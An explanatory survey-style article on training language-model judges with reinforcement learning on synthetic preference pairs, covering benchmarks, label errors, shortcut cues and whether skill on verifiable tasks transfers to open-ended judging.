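# Training language-model judges with reinforcement learning on synthetic preference pairs, and whether skill learned on verifiable tasks carries over to open-ended judging

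## What a trained judge does, and what the transfer question asks

A language-model judge is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that reads a prompt and one or more answers to it and evaluates the answers. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, work badly on open conversation. Any capable model will judge answers if instructed to. Since 2025, several research groups have also trained models specifically to judge, using reinforcement learning on pairs of answers where the researchers already know which is better. Such pairs are easy to make for mathematics, which has answer keys, and hard to make for essays or personal advice. The transfer question is whether a judge that has learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones also gets better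 at telling good essays from poor ones.

### Judges and reward models

The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts judges by their input and output. A pointwise judge sees one answer and usually scores it, while a pairwise judge compares two answers and picks one.

*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example of pairwise judging. A user supplies a description of a French pub, The Phoenix, and asks for only its name and type. Answer A gives both but adds the location and price range. Answer B gives only the name and type. The judge writes a plan to check whether each answer includes both attributes, states them correctly, and adds anything extra. It then applies the plan to both answers and correctly chooses B, though it also faults both for leaving out the word "French",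 which is a debatable complaint.

Judges are most familiar in evaluation, where they replace human graders when developers compare models. Developers can also use them for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers to one prompt and the user sees only the one the judge picks as best. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that on open-ended tasks, selection by a judge gained an average of 7.8 points over a single answer with 4 samples and 17.2 points with 40. The final grader was a language model related to one of the two judges, so some of the gain may reflect preferences the models share. Selection is also harder than comparing a pair. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges are less accurate when they must find the one sound piece of work among four to seven flawed alternatives than when there is only one flawed alternative, though part of the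 drop occurs because each added alternative is another chance to err.

Judges also supply rewards for training other models. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes the kinds of answers that score high more likely. A judge's mistakes do more harm here than in evaluation, because training reinforces whatever the judge overrates.

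The older tool for supplying rewards is the reward model, which outputs a number and no words. A developer typically makes one by taking a language model, replacing its last layer with one that produces a single score, and fitting the scores to preference pairs: prompts with two answers, one labelled better (chosen) and one worse (rejected). Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, give the standard formula. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

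$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about 73%.

A reward model that outputs only a score gives no reasons for it. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked one such model to score explanations of Schrödinger's cat. A correct sentence about quantum superposition got 4.48. The same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false, got 4.47, and a longer version of the false sentence got 4.66. A reader can't tell from these scores where the scoring went wrong, but can at least inspect a judge's written reasoning. That reasoning is also something reinforcement learning can improve. The terminology is not quite settled. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) counts judges as "generative" reward models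 and calls models that only score "discriminative". A pointwise judge also outputs a score, but it writes its reasoning first.

### Checkable tasks and checkable verdicts

A task is verifiable if a program can mark the answer right or wrong, as with a competition problem whose answer is 42 or a programming exercise with unit tests. A task is open-ended if no such check exists. Saha and colleagues contrast grading an essay, which means weighing relevance, clarity and other partly subjective qualities, with grading a mathematical solution, which means checking whether it is correct.

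Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards was first developed for tasks whose answers can be checked. The model attempts the same problem many times, writing out its reasoning each time. A program compares each final answer with the key and awards a point if it is correct. The training algorithm, often Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that earned points. Nobody has to write example reasoning for the model to copy. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the method prominent in early 2025.

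A program can also check a judge's verdicts on essays and advice. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *J4R* that a pairwise judge has only two possible outputs, "A" and "B", so a program can check its verdict as easily as it checks a sum, provided the better answer is known. The way a pair was made can show which answer is better. For example, a researcher can have a model answer a request for travel advice and then a subtly altered version of that request, and present both texts as answers to the original. The first is presumably better, so the judge's choice can be checked even though the advice is open-ended. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, train judges this way on a mixture of mathematics problems and ordinary user requests, with no human comparing the answers. Pairs whose labels come from their construction, or from an automatic check, are called synthetic pairs.

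The word "verifiable" can describe the task or only the verdict, so a judge trained with "verifiable rewards" may have seen many open-ended prompts. The only way to tell is to check the prompts in the training pairs.

A program that marks verdicts checks only whether they match the label. If the altered travel request produced the more useful advice, training would still penalise a judge for preferring it. Labels in mathematics are much more reliable but not perfect, because models sometimes reach a correct final answer through incorrect steps, as Pan and colleagues note.

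### What the test sets measure

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes an order of priority for comparing answers. A judge should first prefer the answer that does what the prompt asks, then the one that is correct, and should consider style only when the answers are equal on both. If the prompt asks for the capital of Spain, the wrong answer "Barcelona" ranks above "1+1=2", which is true but irrelevant. Most standard test sets for judges concentrate on instruction-following and correctness, and far fewer of their labels record which answer people simply like better.

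The cleanest contrast comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Frick, Li and colleagues (2024). Their Preference Proxy Evaluations, or PPE, have two halves. PPE Correctness uses five existing benchmarks with automatic checkers: MMLU-Pro for general knowledge, MATH for mathematics, GPQA for graduate-level science, MBPP-Plus for programming and IFEval for instructions that a program can check. PPE Preference consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. It is the only set discussed here whose labels all come from people's votes, but it is not purely open-ended, since 2,564 of its 16,038 prompts are mathematical. Votes are also noisy. Lambert and colleagues estimate that accuracy on older preference collections cannot exceed 60 to 70%, because annotators disagree with one another.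 PPE Preference probably has a similar kind of ceiling, so a score of 66% there may be close to the best possible, while the same score on PPE Correctness leaves a lot of room for improvement.

JudgeBench tests whether a judge can identify the correct answer to a hard question. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Because the same model wrote both answers in each pair, style gives few clues about which is correct. RM-Bench uses style only as a distraction from substance. Each answer has a short version, a long version, and a long version with formatting, and the "hard" score covers pairs in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate presentation. FollowBenchEval, which Saha and colleagues built, tests whether a judge notices that one of two answers breaks a stated constraint, such as a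 word limit.

RewardBench has four sections that test different kinds of judgement. Chat is open-ended, but many of its pairs set a strong model's answer against a much weaker one's. Chat-Hard contains trick pairs, many with a fluent answer to a slightly different prompt. Safety rewards refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones that merely sound alarming, so it tests a policy about behaviour rather than correctness or taste. Reasoning pairs correct code and mathematics with faulty versions. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor, with one right answer among four in most of its domains. The domains are factuality, precise instruction-following, mathematics, safety, "focus" (staying on topic) and "ties", which tests whether a model treats equally valid answers alike.

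| Test set | Built by | Size | Where the label comes from | Mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | Frick and colleagues | 2,555 prompts, 32 answers each | Answer keys, unit tests, rules | Correctness |
| PPE Preference | Frick and colleagues | 16,038 pairs | Votes by 6,120 people | Taste |
| JudgeBench | Tan and colleagues | 350 pairs | Answer keys and tests | Correctness |
| RewardBench | Lambert and colleagues | 2,985 pairs | Differs by section | A mixture |
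| RewardBench 2 | Malik and colleagues | 1,865 prompts | Differs by domain | Correctness, safety, staying on topic |
| RM-Bench | Liu and colleagues | 1,327 prompts, three styles | Keys, tests, human checks | Substance despite style |
| FollowBenchEval | Saha and colleagues | 205 pairs | Whether all constraints hold | Instruction-following |

Many of the rejected answers in Chat-Hard and the focus domain reply to an altered prompt. Whitehouse and colleagues produce rejected answers the same way for the open-ended part of their training data. A judge trained on such pairs could score higher on these sections by learning to spot replies to the wrong question, without learning more about what makes advice or prose good.

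These sets remain in use. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), from September, still tests on RewardBench 2, both halves of PPE and JudgeBench.

### What counts as chance

A judge that guesses on a single pair is right 50% of the time. Many judges favour an answer because of its position, so researchers often show each pair twice, with the order swapped. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) defines "consistent accuracy", which counts a pair as correct only if the judge identifies the better answer in both orders. A more descriptive name is position-consistent accuracy. By this measure, a judge that guesses independently each time scores about 25%.

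The chance level is approximate because it depends on how a judge guesses. A judge that always outputs "A" scores zero. One that always prefers the longer answer makes the same choice in both orders, and scores 50% if length is unrelated to quality. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o, which scores 50.86% with a simple prompt, as no better than random guessing. That is too harsh if its errors in the two orders were independent, because a judge would then need to be right about 71% of the time in each order to reach that score. Reward models score each answer separately, so order cannot affect them and their chance level stays at 50%. This makes them look better than they should in a table beside pairwise judges.

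Ties also affect the score a judge would get by chance. JudgeBench counts one correct verdict plus one tie as correct, so a judge guessing evenly among "A", "B" and "tie" would score a third. *mimeo* (2026) makes the related point that how often a judge's two verdicts agree by chance also depends on how often it calls ties.

Scoring rules also differ between papers. Whitehouse and colleagues use both response orders for JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, but a single random order for PPE, RewardBench and RM-Bench. Xu and colleagues use both orders for PPE, so the two papers' PPE figures are not comparable. RewardBench 2 has a 25% baseline for another reason: most of its items offer four answers.

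### Three senses of transfer

Transfer means improvement on a kind of judging that the training pairs did not contain. Researchers use the term in at least three senses, and evidence for transfer in one sense can be weak evidence for transfer in another.

*From mathematics to other verifiable tasks.* Here, a judge trained on mathematics pairs has to judge answers about code, logic puzzles or science. This transfer is fairly easy to test, because JudgeBench and PPE Correctness report scores by subject. It is not guaranteed, since skill at judging evidently varies by subject even within one model. Tan and colleagues compared how well models solve the JudgeBench questions with how well they judge answers to them. GPT-4o's overall scores were close (55% for solving and 57% for judging), but it judged far better than it solved in mathematics (75% against 59%) and far worse in coding (60% against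 74%).

*From verifiable tasks to open-ended comparisons.* This kind of transfer matters most because labels are scarce for open-ended prompts. It may be limited, since a judge can check a mathematical solution by solving the problem itself and comparing results, but can't check an essay that way. Training on mathematics may still help because some of the skills it exercises are general, such as reading the prompt closely, deciding what a good answer needs, and checking claims before settling on a verdict. A fair test would be to train a judge on verifiable pairs alone and evaluate it on PPE Preference or the chat sections of RewardBench. A judge trained on a mixture, as in *J1*, has already practised on open-ended prompts, so its gains on them do not by themselves show transfer.

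A judge that picks the better answer more often may still provide a poor training signal. Frick and colleagues tested this with nine reward models. Each chose among answers written by the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the researchers trained a copy of that Llama model on each set of choices. Chatbot Arena visitors then cast 12,190 votes on the results. Four of the nine copies did no better than the original Llama model. The reward models' accuracy on PPE Preference was the best predictor of the voters' ranking, while their scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with it. The sample was small, with nine reward models and one training method, and none of the nine was a judge that reasons in words. A judge's usefulness in training also depends on the policy, which accuracy tests of the judge alone leave out. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model works best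 when it descends from the same base model as the policy, and that performance can fall sharply when it does not.

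## Building pairs from tasks that have an answer key

A language model that solves a problem only some of the time can produce both answers in a preference pair. The developer has the model attempt the problem repeatedly, grades the attempts with a program, and pairs a correct attempt (the chosen answer) with an incorrect one (the rejected answer). This mainly requires computing time and problems with known answers.

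### From a prompt to a finished pair

An invented example of a prompt is "How many positive integers less than 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both?" There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5. Six numbers are multiples of 15 and belong to both groups, so removing them from each leaves 27 + 13 = 40. The answer key contains only the number 40.

One or more models answer the prompt many times, writing out their reasoning. The developer sets the sampling temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, high enough that the attempts differ. Suppose eight attempts end in 40, 46, 40, 41, 40, 46, 40 and 40.

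A program then marks each attempt against the key. For other prompts, it runs unit tests or checks a rule such as a word limit. Five attempts pass. The two that give 46 subtracted the multiples of 15 once instead of twice, and the one that gives 41 wrongly included 100.

If all eight attempts had passed, or all eight had failed, the program would drop the prompt, because there would be nothing to pair. The program keeps this prompt and picks one passing and one failing attempt, say a 40 and a 46.

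If the correct answer always came first, a judge could score perfectly by always outputting "A". Developers therefore either randomise the order, so that half the labels are "A", or include each pair in both orders. Xu, Zhou and colleagues tried both options with ordinary GRPO while developing the judge J4R. The two judges were about equally accurate on JudgeBench (52.0% with balanced labels and 51.7% with both orders), but using both orders doubled the training time. In the example, suppose a coin flip puts the wrong answer first. The finished item consists of the prompt, answer A ending in 46, answer B ending in 40, and the label "B", which the judge does not see.

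Marking answers by rule extends the method to prompts that are partly open-ended. One prompt in IFEval asks for a letter to a friend who has moved away, written in all capitals, with the letter O appearing at least 40 times. A program can count the Os and check the capitals but can't assess whether the letter is warm or even coherent, so the label on the pair records only which answer obeyed the constraints.

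*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared automatically generated checking programs with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that judged by reading. In each pair of answers, the worse one broke either a "hard" constraint (length, format or keywords) or a "soft" one (style or content). The programs picked the better answer in 61% of the hard pairs, against 32% for QwQ-32B. On the soft pairs, the programs scored 13% and QwQ-32B scored 48%. The figures below 50% suggest that ties counted as failures. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write checking programs for a training set of 22,000 instructions, and found almost no errors when they read the programs themselves. They used these programs to train models that write answers, but the programs could also label pairs for a judge.

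### Three training sets

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on about 22,000 pairs taken from Saha and colleagues, and count 5,000 of them as mathematics. The mathematics problems come from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Saha and colleagues had Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral, write several solutions to each problem. They report 4,141 mathematics pairs and 17,588 others, for a total of 21,729, so the figure of 5,000 is probably loose rounding.

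J4R's training set consists of roughly 10,000 pairs, all with an answer key. The prompts come from MATH and from ReClor, a set of multiple-choice questions that test logical reasoning about short passages. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B answered each question 20 times. Xu, Zhou and colleagues chose one weaker model and two stronger ones for variety. They describe their recipe as simple and say they did not try to optimise it.

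*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces TIR-Judge, which can write and run Python code before it reaches a verdict. Of its 26,361 training examples, 14,389 are synthetic and start from prompts with a checkable answer: 7,536 in mathematics, 3,590 in general reasoning and 3,263 in instruction-following, where a program checks the constraints. The rest come from existing preference collections, mainly for code, helpfulness and safety. The totals cover single answers, pairs and longer lists, so they may count some pairs more than once.

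| Judge | Examples with checked answers | Share of training set | Models that wrote the answers | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | 4,141 to 5,000 | About a fifth | Mixtral 8x22B | Several |
| J4R | About 10,000 | All | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B | 20 |
| TIR-Judge | 14,389 | 55% | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-12B | 2 |

Xu, Chen and colleagues also removed training prompts that shared eight consecutive words with any of their test sets. Otherwise, a judge may score well because it has seen the test problems. Tan and colleagues suspect that this happened with RewardBench's mathematics and code pairs, because developers often train reward models on the dataset that supplied the mathematics. The best model scored 97% on those mathematics and code pairs.

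Test problems that share no wording with the training data can still be the same kind of problem. All three training sets draw on MATH, and so does one of the five parts of PPE Correctness, so a better score on that part mostly reflects practice on similar problems. Improvement on graduate-level science questions is better evidence that the skill carries over to new kinds of problems.

### Errors in the labels

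A ninth attempt at the invented problem might count 32 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, subtract 12, and arrive at 40. Both counts are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the program marks the attempt correct. Researchers call this a false positive.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies false positives in the output of a small Qwen3 model. One category is numerical coincidence. In other cases the model makes an error that doesn't affect the final answer, such as finding *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |*x*|. It may also apply a transformation without checking that its conditions hold. In a "miracle step", it writes several confused lines and then the correct result, with nothing to connect them. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a set of model-written olympiad solutions, annotated in detail by people, in which logical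 fallacies and guessing account for most of the flawed reasoning.

The frequency of false positives depends on which model writes the solutions. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that on AIME, a difficult American competition, general-purpose models produced significantly more false positives than models specialised in mathematics. The general-purpose models more often skipped steps or relied on unjustified assumptions. All the models that wrote answers for J1, J4R and TIR-Judge are general-purpose.

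A false positive works badly as the chosen answer in a pair. If the rejected answer's reasoning is sound except for a number miscopied in the last line, a careful judge might well prefer it to the false positive, and training would penalise that verdict. A judge that ignored the reasoning, solved the problem itself and compared final answers would avoid the penalty. False positives therefore probably encourage a habit that doesn't help with judging essays.

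Multiple-choice questions make this worse, and dropping prompts with uniform results does not help. If the model guesses on a question with four options, it will be right about five times in 20 attempts. The chance that all 20 attempts fail is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, so the question almost always survives the filter. It then yields a pair whose chosen answer is no better reasoned than the rejected one. More generally, a correct answer is more likely to be luck when the model is right once in 20 attempts than when it usually solves the problem.

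Checking programs also reject correct answers. When Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench, the program for MMLU-Pro looked for the answer in a fixed text pattern and marked some correct responses wrong because of small formatting differences. A judge could then pick the "better" answer by its formatting. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check whether each response's answer was correct regardless of format, and discarded the responses on which the model and the program disagreed. They inspected the disagreements by hand and confirmed that formatting was the cause.

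That check won't catch a mistake in the key. If the key to the invented problem said 46, the label would be backwards, and the judge would be rewarded for preferring the solution that left out "but not by both". The filter removes some wrong keys on easy problems, because a model that always finds the true answer will never match a wrong key, and the prompt is dropped. Wrong keys on hard problems are more likely to get through, because some attempts will reach the same wrong answer.

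A stronger model can also screen the labels. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected about 109,000 existing preference pairs, including mathematics and code, and kept only those where a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, chose the same answer as the label without seeing it. This should remove many errors, but it also removes correctly labelled pairs that the larger model misjudged, which may be the most instructive.

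### Shortcuts

Tan and colleagues generated all the answers with GPT-4o. They had considered pairing right and wrong answers from different models, but this could have made the correct label too easy to guess. A weak model's mistakes may be obvious, and each model has a recognisable style, so a judge could learn which model's answers to prefer without checking them. Judges also tend to favour answers they wrote themselves.

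J1's mathematics pairs also come from a single model, Mixtral. J4R uses three models and TIR-Judge uses four, and their published recipes do not require both answers in a pair to come from the same model. If pairs mix Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B freely, the larger model, which presumably solves more MATH problems, will supply more of the chosen answers, and a judge that prefers its style will do better than chance. Pairing each model's answers only with its own other answers would remove this clue while keeping the variety of models.

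The clue is even stronger if the right and wrong answers come from different kinds of sources. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built small training sets to adapt their judge to particular domains. Some of their source datasets had correct answers but no incorrect ones, so they used Qwen2.5-72B to generate the incorrect ones. If the correct answers keep the dataset's own wording, a judge can tell the two apart by recognizing Qwen's style.

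Response length can remain a cue to correctness even when one model writes every response. A model may write more when its reasoning goes wrong. Preferring the shorter response would then work on mathematics but fail on requests for detailed advice. Chen and colleagues argue that a judge rewarded only for correct verdicts quickly learns such cues, then writes plausible criteria to justify using them. They propose rewarding the reasoning as well as the verdict.

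A developer can look for shortcuts before training starts. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), a study of what existing judges represent internally, scores how well surface features alone predict the human label. The same test would work on training pairs. A developer could fit a small classifier to features such as length and formatting and see whether it beats 50%. If it does, the judge can exploit those features too, and judges seem inclined to do so. On LLMBar, a test set where the better-looking answer is the worse one, the verdicts of 50 judges matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after the researchers cancelled out position bias.

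### Choosing pairs of the right difficulty

GRPO samples several verdicts on the same pair and compares each verdict's reward with the group's average. If the verdicts are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the average, so reinforcement learning on that pair doesn't improve the judge.

Dropping prompts that a model always or never solves is a rough way to find difficult pairs, because it measures how hard the problem is to solve rather than how hard the pair is to judge. Chen and colleagues measure judging difficulty directly. After an initial round of training on worked examples, they had the judge assess each remaining pair eight times. They kept the pairs it got right between two and six times and sampled 5,000 of them for reinforcement learning. Xu, Chen and colleagues use a looser filter during training, skipping any prompt on which the sampled verdicts are all right or all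 wrong.

The lower limit may also remove bad labels, since a pair that the judge gets "wrong" every time may have its label backwards. But a judge guessing at random would be right two to six times out of eight on 93% of pairs, so the filter also keeps most pairs on which the judge is only guessing. The judge will learn something from some of these, but others will have no difference it could learn to detect.

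Some evidence seems to favour easy pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) divides the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by a language model, into three groups by the gap between the two ratings. It then trains answer-writing models on each group with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate judge or reward model. Models trained on pairs with large gaps did better on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, while those trained on pairs with small gaps learned more slowly and showed a weaker preference for the chosen answer.

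Two answers with nearly equal ratings may have no clear winner, so the label is close to a coin toss. This problem probably doesn't apply much to pairs with an answer key. If one solution ends in 40 and the other in 46, and the key shows which is correct, the label is equally reliable however similar the solutions look. Hard pairs are useful when their labels are reliable, which is one reason verifiable tasks are attractive for training judges. However, the hardest problems also tend to have the most correct answers reached by luck and the most damaging errors in the key.

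The training method also affects which pairs are useful. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) applies the same pairing of right and wrong answers to questions about images, but keeps only pairs that the judge already gets right in both orders, because the judge learns by imitating its own successful reasoning and has nothing to imitate when it gets a pair wrong. The rule also removes verdicts that were right only because of the answer's position, but it excludes the pairs a judge would learn most from under reinforcement learning.

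### Hard test sets from the same procedure

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on the premise that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its own right answers from its wrong ones. They started with difficult questions, building 154 pairs on college-level knowledge from MMLU-Pro, 98 on reasoning and 56 on mathematics from LiveBench, and 42 on competitive programming from LiveCodeBench.

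Using only GPT-4o's answers makes the test unfair to GPT-4o, since the pairs consist of questions on which it is unreliable. To measure this, Tan and colleagues built another 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a comparable Anthropic model at the time. Claude's accuracy fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's, so Claude's pairs also seem to be harder in general. Claude leads by 7.7 points on GPT-4o's pairs and trails by 9.1 on its own, a swing of 16.8 points. If judging pairs built from its own answers lowers each model's accuracy by the same amount, that amount is about 8 points. This estimate is rough because the two sets differ in their mix of subjects, but the effect is large enough to change which model looks like the better judge.

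Pairs that are hard for one generation of models get easier for later ones. Tan and colleagues report a score of 80.9% for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, at its highest effort setting. In August 2026, Qian and colleagues reported that their judge, with only 14 billion parameters, was right in both orders on 68.0% of 620 JudgeBench pairs, which matches the number of pairs in the GPT-4o and Claude sets combined. When the old pairs become too easy, researchers can repeat the procedure with a stronger model, as long as they have questions with known answers that it still sometimes gets wrong.

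Xu, Zhou and colleagues used it to build ReasoningJudgeBench, which has 1,483 pairs and covers kinds of reasoning that JudgeBench lacks. GPT-4o answered each question 20 times, and they paired the right and wrong answers closest in length, so length is a much weaker clue to which is right. The set has 598 pairs on multi-step reasoning, 260 on mathematics, 300 on specialist subjects, and 325 on "everyday" reasoning about causes, common sense and ambiguous language. On recent AIME problems GPT-4o yielded only 15 usable pairs, so they added answers from GPT-4.1-mini.

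In the benchmark's multi-step reasoning section, 289 pairs come from ReClor, which also supplied part of J4R's training set. The questions differ, because J4R was trained on ReClor's training split and the benchmark uses the validation split. But these pairs, which make up nearly half of the section and a fifth of the whole benchmark, still test J4R on a type of question it was trained on. The specialist and everyday sections contain no ReClor or MATH questions, so they better test whether J4R's training carries over to other verifiable tasks.

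## Building pairs for prompts without an answer key

A program can't grade a cover letter or advice about a difficult colleague, so for such prompts researchers often produce the worse answer on purpose. J1, for example, builds its open-ended pairs by using a response to an altered version of the request as the worse answer.

### Altering the instruction

Suppose a user asks, "How do I ask my manager for a raise without sounding ungrateful?" A language model first answers normally, suggesting that the user list recent achievements, look up what similar jobs pay, and name a figure. This response becomes the chosen answer.

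The developer then shows the model the question and its answer, and asks it to write a closely related question with a different meaning and a good answer to the new question. The model might write "How do I ask my manager for more responsibility without sounding pushy?" and recommend volunteering for a specific project. This advice is sound but isn't about pay, so it becomes the rejected answer to the original question.

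The developer discards the modified question and puts the two answers in random order. The judge sees only the original question and the answers, and has to notice that one of them answers a different question.

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) used this method at Meta to train a judge without human comparisons. Their prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and Mixtral 8x22B wrote the altered instructions and both answers. They trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge over five rounds. In each round, a model judged every pair 15 times, writing out its reasoning. Mixtral did this in the first round, and the latest Llama judge did it in later rounds. The researchers kept one judgment per pair that matched the label, dropped the pair if none did, and trained a fresh copy of Llama to imitate those judgments. Accuracy on RewardBench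 rose from 75.4% to 88.3% over the five rounds.

Wang and colleagues also tried the simpler method of asking a model directly for a bad answer. On the same prompts, the resulting judge scored 80.7% on RewardBench, against 83.8% with altered instructions. Earlier work by Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, suggests why. They built the LLMBar test set partly by altering instructions and partly by asking GPT-4 for answers that looked helpful but weren't. Most of the answers GPT-4 wrote this way were either correct or obviously wrong. When it had to explain why 4/16 equals 1/4, for instance, it suggested that the number 4 was playing hide and seek in the fraction. A judge learns little from rejecting such an answer, whereas a sincere answer to a similar question is wrong in a more convincing way.

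### The WildChat pairs in EvalPlanner and J1

Saha and colleagues reused the WildChat answers from *Self-Taught Evaluators* to train EvalPlanner, a judge that writes a plan before it compares answers. WildChat supplied the 17,588 non-mathematical pairs in their training set. They trained EvalPlanner in two rounds of preference optimization on its own good and bad reasoning. The first round used 2,500 prompts from each source, and the second used the rest, about nine-tenths of which came from WildChat.

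Adding more pairs did little by itself. EvalPlanner scored 92.3% on RewardBench after training on the first 5,000 pairs and 92.5% after training on all 22,000 in a single round. Splitting the 22,000 pairs into two rounds, with the improved judge generating new reasoning for the second, gave 93.9%.

Because J1 uses the same pairs, Whitehouse and colleagues could compare reinforcement learning directly with EvalPlanner's method.

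They describe the WildChat prompts as typically subjective and non-verifiable, but Wang and colleagues had already filtered the prompts for reasoning. They had Mixtral sort WildChat into categories, including creative writing, brainstorming and asking for advice, and kept 20,582 prompts that it classed as reasoning, because they expected these to be challenging. The selected prompts lean towards logic and science, while WildChat as a whole has more about relationships and entertainment. One training example in Wang and colleagues' paper asks for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000, which anyone can check with a calculator.

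EvalPlanner's WildChat pairs probably all come from this selection. If so, J1 trained on few poems or personal dilemmas, and the open-ended part of its training set covers a narrower range of prompts than WildChat as a whole.

### What the label records

The label on an altered-instruction pair records which answer the model wrote for the user's actual request, not which answer is wiser or better written. If the advice about asking for a raise is a string of clichés and the advice about responsibility is perceptive and kind, training still rewards the judge for choosing the clichés. This teaches the judge to value relevance, which is defensible because an answer to the wrong question is usually useless.

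A judge might also learn only to favour answers that repeat words from the prompt. The chosen answer in the example probably uses words from the prompt, such as "raise", more often than the rejected one does. A judge that relied on this repetition would be right on many such pairs.

The results of *Self-Taught Evaluators* mostly fit this reading. On RewardBench, the judge improved most in Chat-Hard, which contains many pairs made in a similar way. Its accuracy there rose from 58.9% to 84.2%, compared with a rise from 78.5% to 81.0% in Reasoning. Wang and colleagues also measured agreement with human votes on MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts in eight categories. Overall agreement barely changed, from 77.8% to 78.9%. It rose from 73.8% to 81.8% on coding but fell from 70.0% to 68.5% on writing and from 78.8% to 75.2% on role-play, where taste presumably matters most. These drops could be noise,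 since agreement on mathematics jumped from 73.3% to 82.5% between the fourth and fifth rounds alone, but there is no sign that the judge got better at judging writing.

However, the judge also improved on HelpSteer2, a set of answers that people rated for helpfulness and other qualities. Its position-consistent accuracy on the validation pairs rose from 56.5% to 60.6%, so it learned something that helps it match human ratings as well as spot off-topic answers. It may have learned to attend to correctness, which has the largest weight in the formula that turns those ratings into labels.

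### When the rejected answer is not worse

The method assumes that a good answer to the altered instruction is a bad answer to the original. This assumption sometimes fails because the alteration is too slight. In one example that Zeng and colleagues list, GPT-4 changed a question about why people feel remorse for immoral actions into one about why they feel guilt for unethical behaviour, and a good answer to either question would also be a good answer to the other. ChatGPT, the weaker model they tried first, almost always failed to produce usable alterations, so the quality of the pairs depends heavily on the model that writes them.

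The percentage question shows the same problem in training data. Both answers correctly calculate 35% in almost the same words, but one calls the result a "percentage difference" and the other a "percentage increase". In the printed judgment, both get full marks for accuracy, relevance and clarity, but the first wins on the grounds that the second uses the less precise phrase "percentage calculation" in its working. A model that imitates such judgments learns to invent distinctions.

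Even if the new prompt has a different meaning, for example "How do I negotiate a raise after a good performance review?", its answer might help the original user more than the original answer.

The chosen answer can also be wrong. One LLMBar instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The chosen answer, from a small model, was 144. The rejected answer, written for an altered instruction, gave the general formula, 6*s*², which yields the correct value of 96. Zeng and colleagues inspected every pair by hand, so they caught this and corrected the chosen answer, but a fully automatic pipeline would have rewarded a judge for preferring 144.

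Wang and colleagues' filter offers little protection against such errors, because it needs only one judgment in 15 to match the label. If a label is wrong and the judge correctly disagrees with it 90% of the time, the chance that at least one of 15 independent judgments matches the label is still 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. The pair therefore usually stays in the training set, along with reasoning that reached the wrong conclusion.

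Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) filtered more strictly in *OffsetBias*. They had GPT-4 check that each altered instruction was meaningfully different from the original, and discarded pairs that two existing judges both got right. Together with a check on another kind of pair, these filters removed about 60% of what they had generated. That figure is not an error rate, because many pairs were discarded only for being too easy.

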